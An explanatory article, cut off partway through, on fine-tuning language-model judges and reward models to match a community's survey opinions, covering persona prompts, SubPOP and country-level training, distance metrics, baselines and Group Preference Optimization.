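# Fine-tuning language-model judges on a community's own opinions and preferences

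## What is a community-tuned judge, and how is its closeness to the group measured?

A language-model judge scores, ranks or classifies texts in place of a human rater. It may rate how offensive a forum comment is on a five-point scale, pick the better of two chatbot answers, or mark a post as acceptable or not. A community-tuned judge is one trained further on data from one community to bring its verdicts closer to those the members would give. The community may be a country, a party's voters, an age group or the users of an online forum.

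Developers use judges' verdicts to train other models, so a judge can influence more than the texts it grades. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. A language model writes several responses to the same prompt, and human annotators rank them. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, on those rankings. A reward model is typically a language model that outputs a single score for a response instead of text (*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, 2026). Finally, the developers adjust the first model so that its responses earn higher scores. Because the reward model replaces the annotators at this stage, the first model can pick up the reward model's leanings.

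Reward models commonly rest on a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. If two responses have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

The predicted probability that people prefer the higher-scored response depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 0.2 gives 55%, and a gap of 2.9 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit people's choices. A judge that writes its verdict in words can do the same job by naming the better of two responses, and the pair becomes a training example.

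### The opinions a judge starts with

Much of the evidence on models' opinions comes from two collections of survey questions. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, which contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls on subjects such as guns, privacy and health, with the answers of 60 US demographic groups. Many later studies use a subset of about 500 contentious questions and 22 groups. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA, which gives answers by country to 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. Both were still widely used benchmarks in May 2026, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language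 Models* (2026).

Researchers put a survey question to a model by listing the options as A, B, C and so on, reading the probability that the model gives to each letter as its next word, and rescaling these probabilities to add up to one. The result is the model's opinion distribution. Its human counterpart is the share of a group that chose each answer. Neither dataset contains verdicts on texts, so both measure which opinions a model leans toward, but not how it would grade an essay or a comment.

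*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 open-weight models' ratings of the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments and the politeness of workplace emails with those of human annotators of known gender, age, race and education. When not told whose view to take, all the base models (trained only to continue text) and most of the instruction-tuned ones (trained further to follow requests) gave ratings closer to those of White annotators than to those of Black or Asian annotators. Every model's ratings were closest to those of college-educated annotators. The models matched men and women about equally well. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), which compares models with survey respondents on what counts as reasonable in law, reports a similar tilt toward older, white, male and more educated people, though the differences are modest.

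Models do not all lean toward the same groups. Elle examined seven open reward models, mostly with data gathered in 2024, and found them closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education. Santurkar and colleagues found that base models leaned toward moderate and lower-income groups, while OpenAI's models trained on human feedback leaned toward liberal, wealthy and well-educated ones. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024) traces a shift to the same stage of training. On GlobalOpinionQA, the models agreed more with Nigerian than with US opinion before that stage, and more with US opinion afterwards. A model's answers can also fall between countries' views without matching any of them. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) describes DeepSeek-R1's answers as an average cross-country view with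 little sensitivity to any one country. A community therefore has to measure a particular judge to know how far it is from the community's own views.

### Persona prompts

The simplest remedy is a persona prompt, an instruction that names or describes a group. Santurkar and colleagues used three formats. The first gives group membership as the answer to an earlier survey question, the second gives it in a short biographical statement, and the third tells the model to pretend to be a member. None of them changes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, so a persona prompt can only call up associations that the model already has with the group's name.

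These associations are often cruder than the group's actual views. Durmus and colleagues asked a model from the AI company Anthropic whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, and told it to answer as someone from Russia would. It assigned 73.9% to "morally unacceptable", which about 31% of Russians chose, and 0.5% to "morally acceptable", which 42.1% chose. Occhipinti and colleagues found the same overshoot in judges. Black annotators rated comments as slightly more offensive than the average annotator did, by 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1, but giving instruction-tuned judges a Black persona raised their ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, but a female persona raised the judges' ratings by 0.039.

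Persona prompts have a mixed record. In the test by Occhipinti and colleagues, they helped 10 of 11 base models but only 5 of 12 instruction-tuned judges, and they moved another 5 judges further from the group. Elle found that most reward models matched a group better without the persona. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026), which tested two models on US questions from the World Values Survey, reports no consistent overall gain. Santurkar and colleagues found that most models moved modestly closer to the named group, but models that had matched some groups better than others still did so.

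### Changing the weights

Training can give a model new information about a group. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, applied the two most common training methods to the same data. They rewrote OpinionQA questions as things a user might ask a chatbot, and had a model write replies arguing for each answer. For each group, they labeled replies "chosen" if they argued for the group's most common answer and "rejected" otherwise.

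Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses only the chosen replies. It adjusts the model's weights to make those replies more likely, word by word, given the question. The same method can train directly on survey results, using the percentage of the group that chose each option as the target instead of a single reply.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses both replies. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model for comparison. If p is the probability that the model in training gives to a reply and p₀ the probability under the frozen copy, DPO widens the margin

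log(p/p₀) for the chosen reply − log(p/p₀) for the rejected reply.

The model learns to separate the two, and the comparison with the frozen copy discourages it from drifting far from where it began.

Either method can train all of a model's weights or only a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, which is a small set of added weights. With an adapter, the original weights stay fixed, and training fits two thin matrices whose product is added to one of the model's large matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 adapter for it holds 65,536. A developer can therefore keep one base model and a separate adapter for each community, as Zhao, Xiao and colleagues did for 13 groups.

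### What goes in, and what a study tests

Group preference data come in several kinds. Survey answers tie opinions to a known group, often through careful sampling, but they concern issues rather than texts. A community's own writing is plentiful and reflects its vocabulary and concerns, but the people who post most may not resemble the rest. Votes, ratings and choices between two responses are closest to what a judge does. However, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that people can only choose among the candidates they see, and that a click or a reply is not always an endorsement. One kind of data can also be converted into another. *Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) presents a method that adapts to a new group from a few answers. Zhao, Dang and Grover treat the share of a group that chose a survey option as the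 group's preference score for that option.

After training, a study may test whether the model predicts the group's opinions, writes text the group would like, or judges texts as the group would. Success at one does not guarantee success at the others. Santurkar and colleagues left open whether leanings measured by multiple choice carry over into free text. Judging also adds its own sources of error. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* lists known biases of judges, including favoring longer answers and answers in a certain position. A judge could reproduce a group's views on immigration exactly and still prefer one essay on the subject over another because it is longer.

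Studies also differ in what they count as representing a group. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) gives two definitions that recur throughout this literature. A model has steerable pluralism if its responses faithfully reflect a group or perspective that someone specifies. It has distributional pluralism with respect to a population if it is as likely to give each answer as that population is. A judge can meet the first definition by returning one verdict on behalf of a group, but to meet the second it must also reproduce the group's disagreements.

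### Measures of closeness

The simplest measure is modal-answer match, the share of questions on which the model's most probable answer is also the group's most common answer. It suits a system that must give one verdict at a time, but it discards most of the data. Suppose 55% of a group say that a comment breaks the rules and 45% say it doesn't, and a model puts 95% on "yes". The modal answers agree, so the model gets full marks on that question, even though it gives the minority's answer a probability of only 5%.

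The Wasserstein distance captures this difference by multiplying the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other by the number of steps it must move along the answer scale. For ordered answers, one can compute it by keeping a running total of the shares in each distribution, starting from the first option, and summing the gaps between the two totals at each step. In the example, 0.40 of the probability must move one step, so the distance is 0.40. Santurkar and colleagues divide the distance by its largest possible value, which is the number of options minus one, and subtract the result from 1. This gives an alignment score between 0 and 1, which is 0.60 in the example.

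The alignment score is more informative than simpler measures on longer scales because it reflects how far a model's answer is from the group's. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale, a model that answers "a fair amount" is one step away and scores 0.67, while a model that answers "not at all" is three steps away and scores 0. An average rating can hide differences between groups. Occhipinti and colleagues describe a Reddit comment that four men and four women rated for offensiveness. Both groups had the same mean, but the men's ratings clustered in the middle of the scale, while two of the women chose the lowest rating and one chose the highest.

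Many survey questions, including many in GlobalOpinionQA, have answers with no natural order, such as a choice among causes or institutions. Durmus and colleagues score that dataset with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which ignores order. One first averages the two distributions, then measures each one's Kullback-Leibler divergence from that average (the sum, over the answers, of each share times the logarithm of its ratio to the average share). The distance is the square root of the mean of the two divergences. With base-2 logarithms it runs from 0 to 1, and the example comes to 0.41. Omitting the square root gives 0.17, and keeping it but using natural logarithms gives 0.34. Scores from different studies are comparable only if these choices match, and Wu and Bodhwani ask authors to state exactly what they computed.

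A small measured distance between a model and a group can hide the loss of a minority view. Wu and Bodhwani imagine a group that splits 70%, 20% and 10% over three answers and a model that predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The model misplaces only 10% of the probability, but it gives no weight to the answer that one person in ten chose.

The worked example is realistic. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option. It came close to the most common views of liberals and moderates but did not reproduce the spread of opinion within those groups. The two kinds of measure can also rank methods differently. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) tested Modular Pluralism, a system in which small community models advise a larger one. The system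 picked a group's most common answer far more often than a prompted model did, but it was further from the groups in Wasserstein distance than a blind guess was.

For judges that compare two responses, the usual measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the judge ranks higher the response that people preferred. A coin toss scores 50%. The highest possible score depends on what counts as correct. If a group splits 55 to 45 on every pair, a judge that always sides with the majority gets 55% when scored against individual votes, and no judge can do better on average. The same judge gets 100% when scored against the majority's choice. Pairwise accuracy also ignores how large the score gap is. A reward model that predicts a 55% majority and one that predicts 95% pick the same winner. The size of the gap doesn't matter when a developer only keeps the best of several responses, but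 it can matter when the developer trains a model on the scores themselves.

### Reference points

Suh and colleagues computed two reference points for interpreting these distances, using 22 groups in OpinionQA. A uniform guess, which gives every option the same probability, has an average Wasserstein distance of 0.178. When they redrew respondents at random from the same group and compared the new sample with the original, the distance was 0.031. Persona prompts in the survey format were the best of the three formats for most models. Their distances ranged from 0.173 for Llama-2-7B, barely better than the uniform guess, to 0.138 for the much larger Llama-3-70B.

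Comparing a model with its unmodified version isolates the effect of training or prompting. Wu and Bodhwani measure the model's distance from the same human answers before and after the intervention, then subtract the second distance from the first. A positive result means that the model moved toward the group. A large change in the model's answers is not enough to show this, because they could also have moved away from the group's.

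A stricter baseline is the average of the whole population's answers. Santurkar and colleagues found that all 60 groups they studied were closer to the US public as a whole than any of the nine models was. Copying the national figures would therefore probably have matched most groups better than those models did. An average can also beat a model at predicting individuals' answers. In *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), a language model's predictions correlated at 0.350 with the answers of 1,567 participants, while the average of everyone else's answers correlated at 0.415. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compares models with both the most common answer overall and a lookup table of answers by demographic group.

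*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) leaves out such comparisons because they require the answers the model is supposed to predict. That objection is fair when forecasting a survey nobody has run, but it is weaker when testing a community-tuned judge. In that case, the researcher already has the human answers and wants to know whether the judge learned what sets the group apart or only what most people think.

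The distance between two samples of the same group limits what any score can show, and it grows as groups shrink. In Suh and colleagues' data, it was 0.013 for Americans aged 65 and over and 0.043 for those who did not finish high school. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues discard a question for a group unless more than 30 of its members answered it. Even so, if a community splits 55 to 45, nearly one in four random samples of 30 people will show a majority for the wrong side. Two such samples differ by about 0.10 on average, compared with less than 0.02 for two samples of 1,000. The model in the worked example is 0.40 away from its group, which is well above both figures, but a difference of 0.05 between two tuned judges could be sampling noise if only 30 people had answered.

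## How far does training on survey answers move a model toward a group?

The most direct way to teach a model a group's opinions is to train it on the group's survey answers. Suh and colleagues built SubPOP for this purpose, a dataset that pairs questions from US polls with the answers of 22 groups. It was 6.5 times as large as earlier datasets of its kind. Their study and the others in this section measured how well a model predicts opinions, but none had a model grade or rank texts.

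### Training on the full opinion distribution

Each SubPOP example consists of a group label, a survey question and the group's opinion distribution. The label uses the survey-answer format for persona prompts. The prompt for the South, for example, begins with a question about which part of the United States the respondent lives in, followed by the answer "South". Suh and colleagues then train a LoRA adapter to bring the model's opinion distribution closer to the group's.

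The quantity that training reduces, called the loss, is the forward Kullback-Leibler divergence. If p(a) is the share of the group that chose answer a and m(a) is the model's probability for that answer, the loss for one group and one question is

Σ p(a) × log( p(a) / m(a) ),

summed over the answers. Training lowers the average of this sum over all groups and questions.

One SubPOP question asks how likely it is these days that a woman will lose out on a job or promotion to an equally or less qualified man. The four options run from "very likely" to "very unlikely". In an invented example, Southerners split 20%, 50%, 20% and 10% over the options, while the model gives them 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%. With natural logarithms, the four terms of the loss are −0.22, 0.46, 0.14 and 0, which add up to 0.38. A perfect match would give 0. A training step changes the model's score for each option in proportion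 to the group's share minus the model's. These differences are −0.40 for "very likely", +0.30 for "somewhat likely", +0.10 for "not very likely" and 0 for "very unlikely".

"Forward" refers to the order of the two distributions in the formula. Each term is weighted by the human share, so the loss rises steeply when the model gives a low probability to an answer that many people chose. If the model had put only 1% on "somewhat likely", that term alone would be 1.96. The formula doesn't account for the order of the options. Suh and colleagues also tried training with the Wasserstein distance, which does, but the Wasserstein distance on held-out questions was about the same either way. They kept the Kullback-Leibler loss because it also works for questions whose answers have no order.

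### Training on single answers instead

A simpler target is the group's modal (most common) answer alone, but a model that learns it perfectly can end up further from the group. In the example, the model would put 100% on "somewhat likely". That would leave it 0.60 steps from the Southerners in Wasserstein distance, compared with 0.50 before training and 0.40 for a uniform guess.

Suh and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on either each group's most common answer to a question or the full distribution of its answers. On OpinionQA, the untuned model's average distance from the groups was 0.173. Training on the most common answers reduced it slightly, to 0.163, and training on the full distributions reduced it to 0.106.

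Researchers can also copy each question many times and attach a single answer to each copy, in proportion to the group's shares. With 100 copies of the example question, 20 would carry "very likely" and 50 "somewhat likely". The average effect of the copies on the model is the same as that of the full distribution, apart from rounding. The resulting distances were therefore close to the full distribution's, at 0.110 with 50 copies and 0.107 with 100. Suh and colleagues argue that rounding can't fully explain the advantage of full distributions, but the differences of 0.004 and 0.001 are smaller than the rounding errors they quote, 0.010 and 0.005. The clearer advantage of full distributions is that they need only one training example per question instead of 50 or 100.

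Modal training can also miss the average opinion of the population it targets. In *Population Fidelity* (2026), da Silva, Lukk and colleagues tested the style of training introduced by CultureLLM, an earlier method with one target answer per question. They tuned six open models toward Germany and, separately, toward Mexico, then tested them on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and social trust, which the training questions did not cover. On a scale from 0 to 1, tuning toward Mexico moved the models' average answer 0.038 closer to the Mexican average, but tuning toward Germany moved it 0.084 further from the German average. For both countries, the models reproduced less of the variation between demographic groups after tuning.

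A model trained on one group's single answers may also lose the ability to answer for others. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) reports that after such training, steerability on political survey questions, meaning the model's ability to take up a perspective named in the prompt, fell from 46% to 31%. Further training on recognizing which response matches which group raised it to 66% and left the model's default answers largely unchanged. SubPOP's design should reduce this risk, because one model learns the answers of all 22 groups and has to use the group label to tell them apart.

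### Results on new questions

SubPOP's training set contains 3,229 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel. Its 22 groups are defined by region, education, gender, race, income, party, ideology or religion, and each supplies the same number of examples. Suh and colleagues tuned four base models and tested them on the contentious subset of OpinionQA, which comes from Pew polls outside the training set, and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which NORC at the University of Chicago designs and runs.

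The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the 22 groups. "Best prompt" is the lowest distance each untuned model reached with any of the persona prompts or with a prompt that added five example questions and the group's answers.

| Model | OpinionQA, best prompt | OpinionQA, tuned | Reduction | General Social Survey, best prompt | General Social Survey, tuned | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
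| Llama-2-7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 39% | 0.206 | 0.121 | 41% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 40% | 0.194 | 0.113 | 42% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 37% | 0.175 | 0.115 | 34% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 32% | 0.160 | 0.096 | 40% |
| Uniform guess | 0.178 | | | 0.208 | | |
| Two samples of the same people | 0.031 | | | 0.033 | | |

After training, Llama-2-7B was closer to the groups than Llama-3-70B, a model ten times its size that was prompted but not tuned. The trained model was still more than three times as far from the groups as two samples of the same group are from each other.

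Suh and colleagues also calculate how far training closes the gap above the sampling distance. For Llama-2-7B, the gap was 0.173 − 0.031 = 0.142, and training removed 0.067 of it, or 47%. For individual groups, the reduction ranges from 38% to 54% and averages 46.7%. Training closed 49% of the gap for Llama-2-13B, 47% for Mistral-7B and 41% for Llama-3-70B.

Suh and colleagues' headline figure is a 32% to 46% reduction in distance on OpinionQA against the best baselines, but the distances in their table imply 32% to 40%. Two other calculations for Llama-2-7B give about 46%, but neither measures the reduction from the best prompt. One is the average share of the gap closed. The other is the reduction from the prompt that tells the model to pretend to be a group member, which was the worst of the three persona prompts for that model.

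Judges are usually instruction-tuned models, which start further from a group's answers than base models do. When prompted, the chat version of Llama-2-7B had a distance of 0.308 on OpinionQA, far worse than a uniform guess, because it put most of its probability on a single letter. Survey training reduced the distance to 0.109, almost the same as the tuned base model's. On the General Social Survey, the tuned chat model was still worse than the tuned base model, at 0.148 against 0.121.

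The gains also varied by subject. On OpinionQA's poll about trust in science, tuning cut Llama-2-7B's distance from 0.159 to 0.053. On the poll about guns, a subject that no training poll focused on, the distance fell only from 0.191 to 0.145. More training questions kept improving the average, with diminishing returns.

### New groups and the effect of the label

Suh and colleagues also tested groups that were missing from the training data. Llama-2-7B's distance from 18- to 29-year-olds fell from 0.185 to 0.096, and from people aged 65 and over it fell from 0.195 to 0.115, although no training example had an age label. Across the age groups, training closed an average of 45% of the gap, nearly as much as for groups in the training data. The gap closed least for people whose race was recorded as "other" (28%) and for Orthodox Christians (30%).

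The model had not seen the labels for these groups in training, but its training data included answers from their members. Young people, for example, had answered the training polls, and their answers are part of the figures for men, Southerners and Democrats. A model that had learned only how Americans in general tend to answer would therefore also have moved closer to young people. Suh and colleagues tested whether the tuned model used the label by giving it the wrong one.

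Suh and colleagues took two groups at a time, asked the model to answer as one of them, and measured the distance between its answers and the real answers of the other. This distance should grow as the two groups' real opinions diverge if the model has learned what the labels mean, but changing the label in the prompt should make no difference if the model ignores it. Among people, disagreement grows with the difference in education. Those who did not finish high school, for example, are closer in opinion to high school graduates than to people with postgraduate degrees. The tuned Llama-2-7B reproduced a similar pattern over six levels of education, four of which were missing from its training data, while the untuned model did not. The tuned model also followed the human pattern for age, party and ideology, but it predicted the "other" racial category poorly. They suggest that such a mixed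 group's views are hard to infer from those of the four racial groups in the training data.

This is good evidence that the label changes the answers in a sensible direction. But it doesn't show how much of the improvement from 0.173 to 0.106 depends on the label, because a model can rank groups correctly while making the differences between them far too small or too large. A comparison with the national average would have shown this directly, but the paper doesn't include one.

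### Training on whole countries

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, used the same loss to train seven open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on the 2017–2022 wave of the World Values Survey. The training data covered answers from 46 countries to 150 questions. They tested the models on countries left out of training, on political questions left out of training, and on the left-out questions in the left-out countries. The left-out countries were eight in Africa and eleven with medium-sized economies, with Nigeria and Morocco in both sets.

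Training reduced all seven models' average Wasserstein distances from the countries, from a range of 0.095 to 0.136 down to 0.067 to 0.081. Llama3-8B-Instruct improved the most, from 0.136 to 0.067. Its modal-answer match for ten of the training countries also rose from 47% to 56% on a different survey, Pew's Global Attitudes. However, all the models' answers, tuned or not, varied less from country to country than people's answers did.

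Cao and colleagues then repeated the tests with a randomly chosen country's name instead of the right one. The results for Llama3-8B-Instruct show how much the name contributed.

| Test | Untuned | Tuned, wrong country | Tuned, right country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training questions, African countries | 0.139 | 0.077 | 0.060 |
| Training questions, medium-economy countries | 0.145 | 0.073 | 0.053 |
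| New questions, training countries | 0.130 | 0.077 | 0.073 |
| New questions, African countries | 0.126 | 0.082 | 0.080 |
| New questions, medium-economy countries | 0.141 | 0.071 | 0.067 |
| Average | 0.136 | 0.076 | 0.067 |

On average, the tuned model kept 87% of its improvement when the prompt named the wrong country. On new questions it kept more than 90%, and naming the right country added only 0.002 to 0.004 to the improvement. Across the seven models, 63% to 88% of the average improvement remained when the name was wrong. The models therefore mostly learned how people in general spread their answers over survey options. They used the country's name mainly on questions for which they had already seen other countries' answers.

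Using a wrong country name as the comparison is, if anything, generous to the tuned models, because it steers the prediction toward some other country. Averaging a model's predictions over many countries would let errors in opposite directions cancel. The average over all countries can't be further from the truth than the model's predictions for individual countries are on average.

Cao and colleagues tested an average, but the result is hard to interpret. For questions in the training set, they predicted the mean answer of the training countries. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1 based on the Jensen-Shannon measure, this scored 0.51 for the African countries, while the tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct scored 0.83 when given the wrong country's name. A model trained on those same countries' answers should not beat their mean by so much with the wrong name. The baseline needs checking before anyone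 concludes that averages do badly.

The results also depend on how the question is laid out. When Cao and colleagues shuffled the answer options, similarity fell by an amount they call small. Llama3-8B-Instruct lost about an eighth of its improvement on new questions and between a quarter and a third on training questions. Pham, Qu and colleagues, in *Distributional Alignment for Large Language Models under Domain Shift*, describe this sensitivity as a general weakness of reading opinions from the probabilities of answer letters, which can change with minor differences in wording or formatting.

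Because the gains on new questions depend so little on the country, methods without survey training can compete on those questions. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) presents a method that models differences across and within demographic groups when it answers, without training on opinion distributions. When the test questions did not overlap with the training questions, it came closer to the real distributions than Cao and colleagues' method on three of four underlying models. Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025), in *Prompts to Proxies*, also leave the model's weights unchanged. They prompt one model to play many characters, then use a population's answers to some questions to choose a few characters and set how much each one counts. The characters' combined answers are used to predict the population's answers to the rest of the survey. This method performed competitively with a survey-tuned model while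 using less than 3% of the training data.

### Would the national average do nearly as well?

As Santurkar and colleagues' results suggested, the national average is a hard baseline to beat, because most groups within a country answer most questions in similar ways. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) compares a tuned model with this baseline. Imam tuned an open-weight model on more than 12 million published answer distributions from about 40 European countries. The model's input includes the national result for a question, and the model learns to predict how a given group's answers differ from that result. Imam scores the predictions by total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change to match the real result.

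On 278 held-out questions, the national average was off by 5.6% of answers and the tuned model by 4.5%, a 19% reduction. On newer releases of the opinion surveys used in training, the errors were 7.2% and 6.5%, a reduction of about 10%. The tuned model beat the national average in both tests, but only by about one answer in a hundred.

Part of that gain doesn't need a language model. Imam also built a simple statistical model, which takes the national figure and adds the group's typical departure from it on earlier questions with the same answer format. It was off by 5.1% on the held-out questions, so it captured nearly half of the tuned model's advantage. The language model was better at predicting which way a group would depart from the national result. Among differences too large to be sampling noise, the language model got the direction right 84% of the time, against 77% for the statistical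 model.

The advantage depended on familiar surveys. Almost all the held-out questions came from survey series that the model had trained on. In an earlier version of the system, adjusting for groups raised the prediction error on a transit operator's survey from 5.1% to 6.2%. Imam added a rule that returns the national figure when past questions from a survey give no reason to trust the adjustments. On questions with new wording, Anthropic's general models Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 were more accurate than the tuned model when given the same input. Imam founded the company that sells the system and has not released its data or weights, so outsiders cannot repeat the training.

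*Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) also trains a model to preserve the differences between people of different backgrounds, then uses those differences to estimate one background's answers from all the others. The study includes the training set's own distribution as a baseline to show whether a tuned model adds anything to its training data.

### Retesting both methods on other groups

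The most critical retest is by da Silva and colleagues, who trained a small open model, Qwen3-VL-2B-Thinking, with the published data and methods of both SubPOP and Cao and colleagues. They tested it on the four World Values Survey questions about happiness, ideology, religious attendance and trust. Their groups, up to 687 in five countries, were much narrower than SubPOP's. The people in each group shared a country, survey wave, sex, age bracket, education level, employment status and marital status.

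They first tested predicting the same average answer for every group. On each of the four questions, this average was closer to the groups' answers than either tuned model. The comparison favors the average because it is calculated from the real answers to the test questions. But Cao and colleagues' training data included the happiness and trust questions for four of the five countries, and the model trained on that data still did worse than the average on those questions. The average also matched or beat 157 of 164 other test runs of untuned models and models tuned in the CultureLLM style.

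Distance alone can't show whether a model has the differences between groups right. A model could swap the opinions of two groups and still be fairly close to both. Da Silva and colleagues therefore added two measures. The first is a ratio comparing the typical distance between groups in the model's answers with that in the survey, where 1 means the right amount of variation. The second is a rank correlation that shows whether the same pairs of groups are close together or far apart in the model's answers and the survey. Their fidelity score combines these two measures with closeness to each group.

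By these measures, SubPOP training made the small model worse. The median ratio fell from 0.56 to 0.26, so the tuned model's answers varied between groups only about a quarter as much as real answers do. The median correlation, already close to zero at 0.055, fell to 0.032. Da Silva and colleagues read the answers to the four questions both from letter probabilities and from sampled replies, which gives eight results. The fidelity score fell in six and rose in the other two, both for religious attendance, the subject with the most overlap with SubPOP's training questions. Training on Cao and colleagues' country data left the ratio almost unchanged, at 0.55, and raised the correlation slightly, to 0.082. The fidelity score rose in three results, fell in three and stayed at zero in two.

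These findings are compatible with the education test because they concern a different kind of group. Training on SubPOP teaches a model how US groups defined by one trait differ from one another. Da Silva and colleagues asked the trained model about people defined by seven traits at once, most of them outside the United States, and they present the result as a test of transfer between datasets. It suggests that a judge tuned on broad national groups may do poorly for a narrower community, such as retired women in one country, whose answers were not in the training data.

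## How does Group Preference Optimization adapt to a new group from a few answers?

Group Preference Optimization (GPO), which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2023, adapts to a new group using the group's answers to a few questions instead of a group label. Even a community too narrow to appear in any survey can supply these answers. GPO first trains on many groups, learning to predict a group's answers to some questions from its answers to others. It can then use a new group's few answers to predict the rest without further training. Researchers call this approach meta-learning because the model learns from many groups how to adapt quickly to a new one.

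The language model itself stays unchanged. GPO adds a separate, much smaller network that scores answers on the group's behalf. (Group Distributional Preference Optimization, despite its name, is a different method.)

### The algorithm

Training uses the survey answers of a set of training groups and runs as follows.

1. A frozen language model reads a question together with one of its answer options and turns the pair into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the text. A question with four options yields four embeddings. GPO computes them once and stores them.
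2. GPO attaches to each embedding, x, the share of the group that chose that option, y.
3. GPO picks a training group at random and splits its questions into context and targets. All options of a question go to the same side. The size of the context also varies at random, so the network practices with both short and long contexts.
4. A transformer, the type of network that language models also use, receives the context embeddings with their shares and the target embeddings with a 0 in place of the share. It predicts the missing shares.
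5. Training adjusts the transformer to make the true shares more probable, then returns to step 3.

If a group has n points and the first m are context, training maximizes

E [ Σ log p( yᵢ | xᵢ, x₁, y₁, …, xₘ, yₘ ) ],

where the sum runs over the targets, i = m+1 to n, and E is the average over training groups and context sizes. For a network that treats its errors as bell-shaped with a fixed spread, this is the same as minimizing the squared error.

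Each term in the sum contains only one target share because Zhao and colleagues assume that the target shares are independent once the context is known. They also tried versions that model links between them, but saw no noticeable improvement.

The choice of embedding matters more. A language model produces one embedding for each token (a word or part of a word), and GPO averages them. Averaging gave an alignment score of 0.946 on OpinionQA, compared with 0.903 when GPO used only the last token's embedding.

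### Why order plays no role

In a transformer, each item in a sequence takes in information from other items through attention, with weights that depend on how well the two match. Language models also add positional encodings, which mark each item's place, because "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" mean different things. A group's survey answers have no meaningful order, so Zhao and colleagues leave the encodings out, and shuffling the context doesn't change the predictions. But if embeddings and shares entered as separate items, the network would then have no way to match each share to its option. GPO therefore joins each embedding and its share into a single item.

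In GPO, context items attend to one another, but each target attends only to the context. Other targets hold no information about the group because they have a 0 in place of the share. The restriction also keeps GPO's prediction for a question the same whether it predicts that question alone or with a hundred others. A judge needs this property too, since its score for a text shouldn't depend on which other texts it is scoring.

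Zhao and colleagues compared this design with a standard transformer, which keeps the positional encodings and predicts the targets one after another. GPO scored higher at every training-set size tested: 0.798 against 0.780 with 40% of the groups in the training set, 0.820 against 0.782 with 60%, and 0.799 against 0.772 with 80%. These scores appear to come from GlobalOpinionQA.

### From context answers to a prediction

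Suppose a residents' association has answered two questions about local traffic, and GPO has to predict the association's answer to a third question about whether the town should close the main street to cars. The numbers below are invented, and the example uses a single attention step instead of GPO's six layers.

| Context answer | Share of the group | Weight for "close it" | Weight for "keep it open" |
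|---|---|---|---|
| More buses: yes | 70% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| More buses: no | 30% | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| More parking: yes | 20% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| More parking: no | 80% | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The network has learned these weights from other groups. A weight is high if groups that favored one answer also tended to favor the other. For "close it", the weighted average of the shares is

0.5 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.64.

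For "keep it open" it is 0.34. Suppose later layers multiply both by 4, giving raw scores of 2.56 and 1.36. A function called softmax then turns these scores into shares that add up to one. It raises e to the power of each score, giving 12.9 and 3.9, and divides each result by their sum. GPO predicts that 77% of the association would close the street and 23% would keep it open. The softmax is the first step that compares the two options' scores, because targets can't attend to each other.

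A second association with the opposite views, 30% for more buses and 80% for more parking, would get averages of 0.36 and 0.66 from the same weights. GPO would then predict 23% for closing the street. The network is the same in both cases, and only the context differs. (In the real network the attention weights can also change with the context.)

This calculation doesn't use the group's name. When Zhao and colleagues added an embedding of a description of the group, scores on OpinionQA fell by 0.010 to 0.020. They suggest that GPO's small network, unlike a language model, lacks the general knowledge needed to interpret a description of an unfamiliar group.

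### Tests on groups, countries and individuals

Zhao and colleagues tested how well GPO predicts opinions, using data on 22 US groups from OpinionQA and 14 countries from GlobalOpinionQA. They trained GPO on 40%, 60% or 80% of the groups and tested it on the rest. The embeddings came from either Alpaca-7B, an early LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 instructions and responses, or Llama2-13B-chat. For each new group, GPO received 15 context samples with Alpaca embeddings or 20 with Llama2 embeddings.

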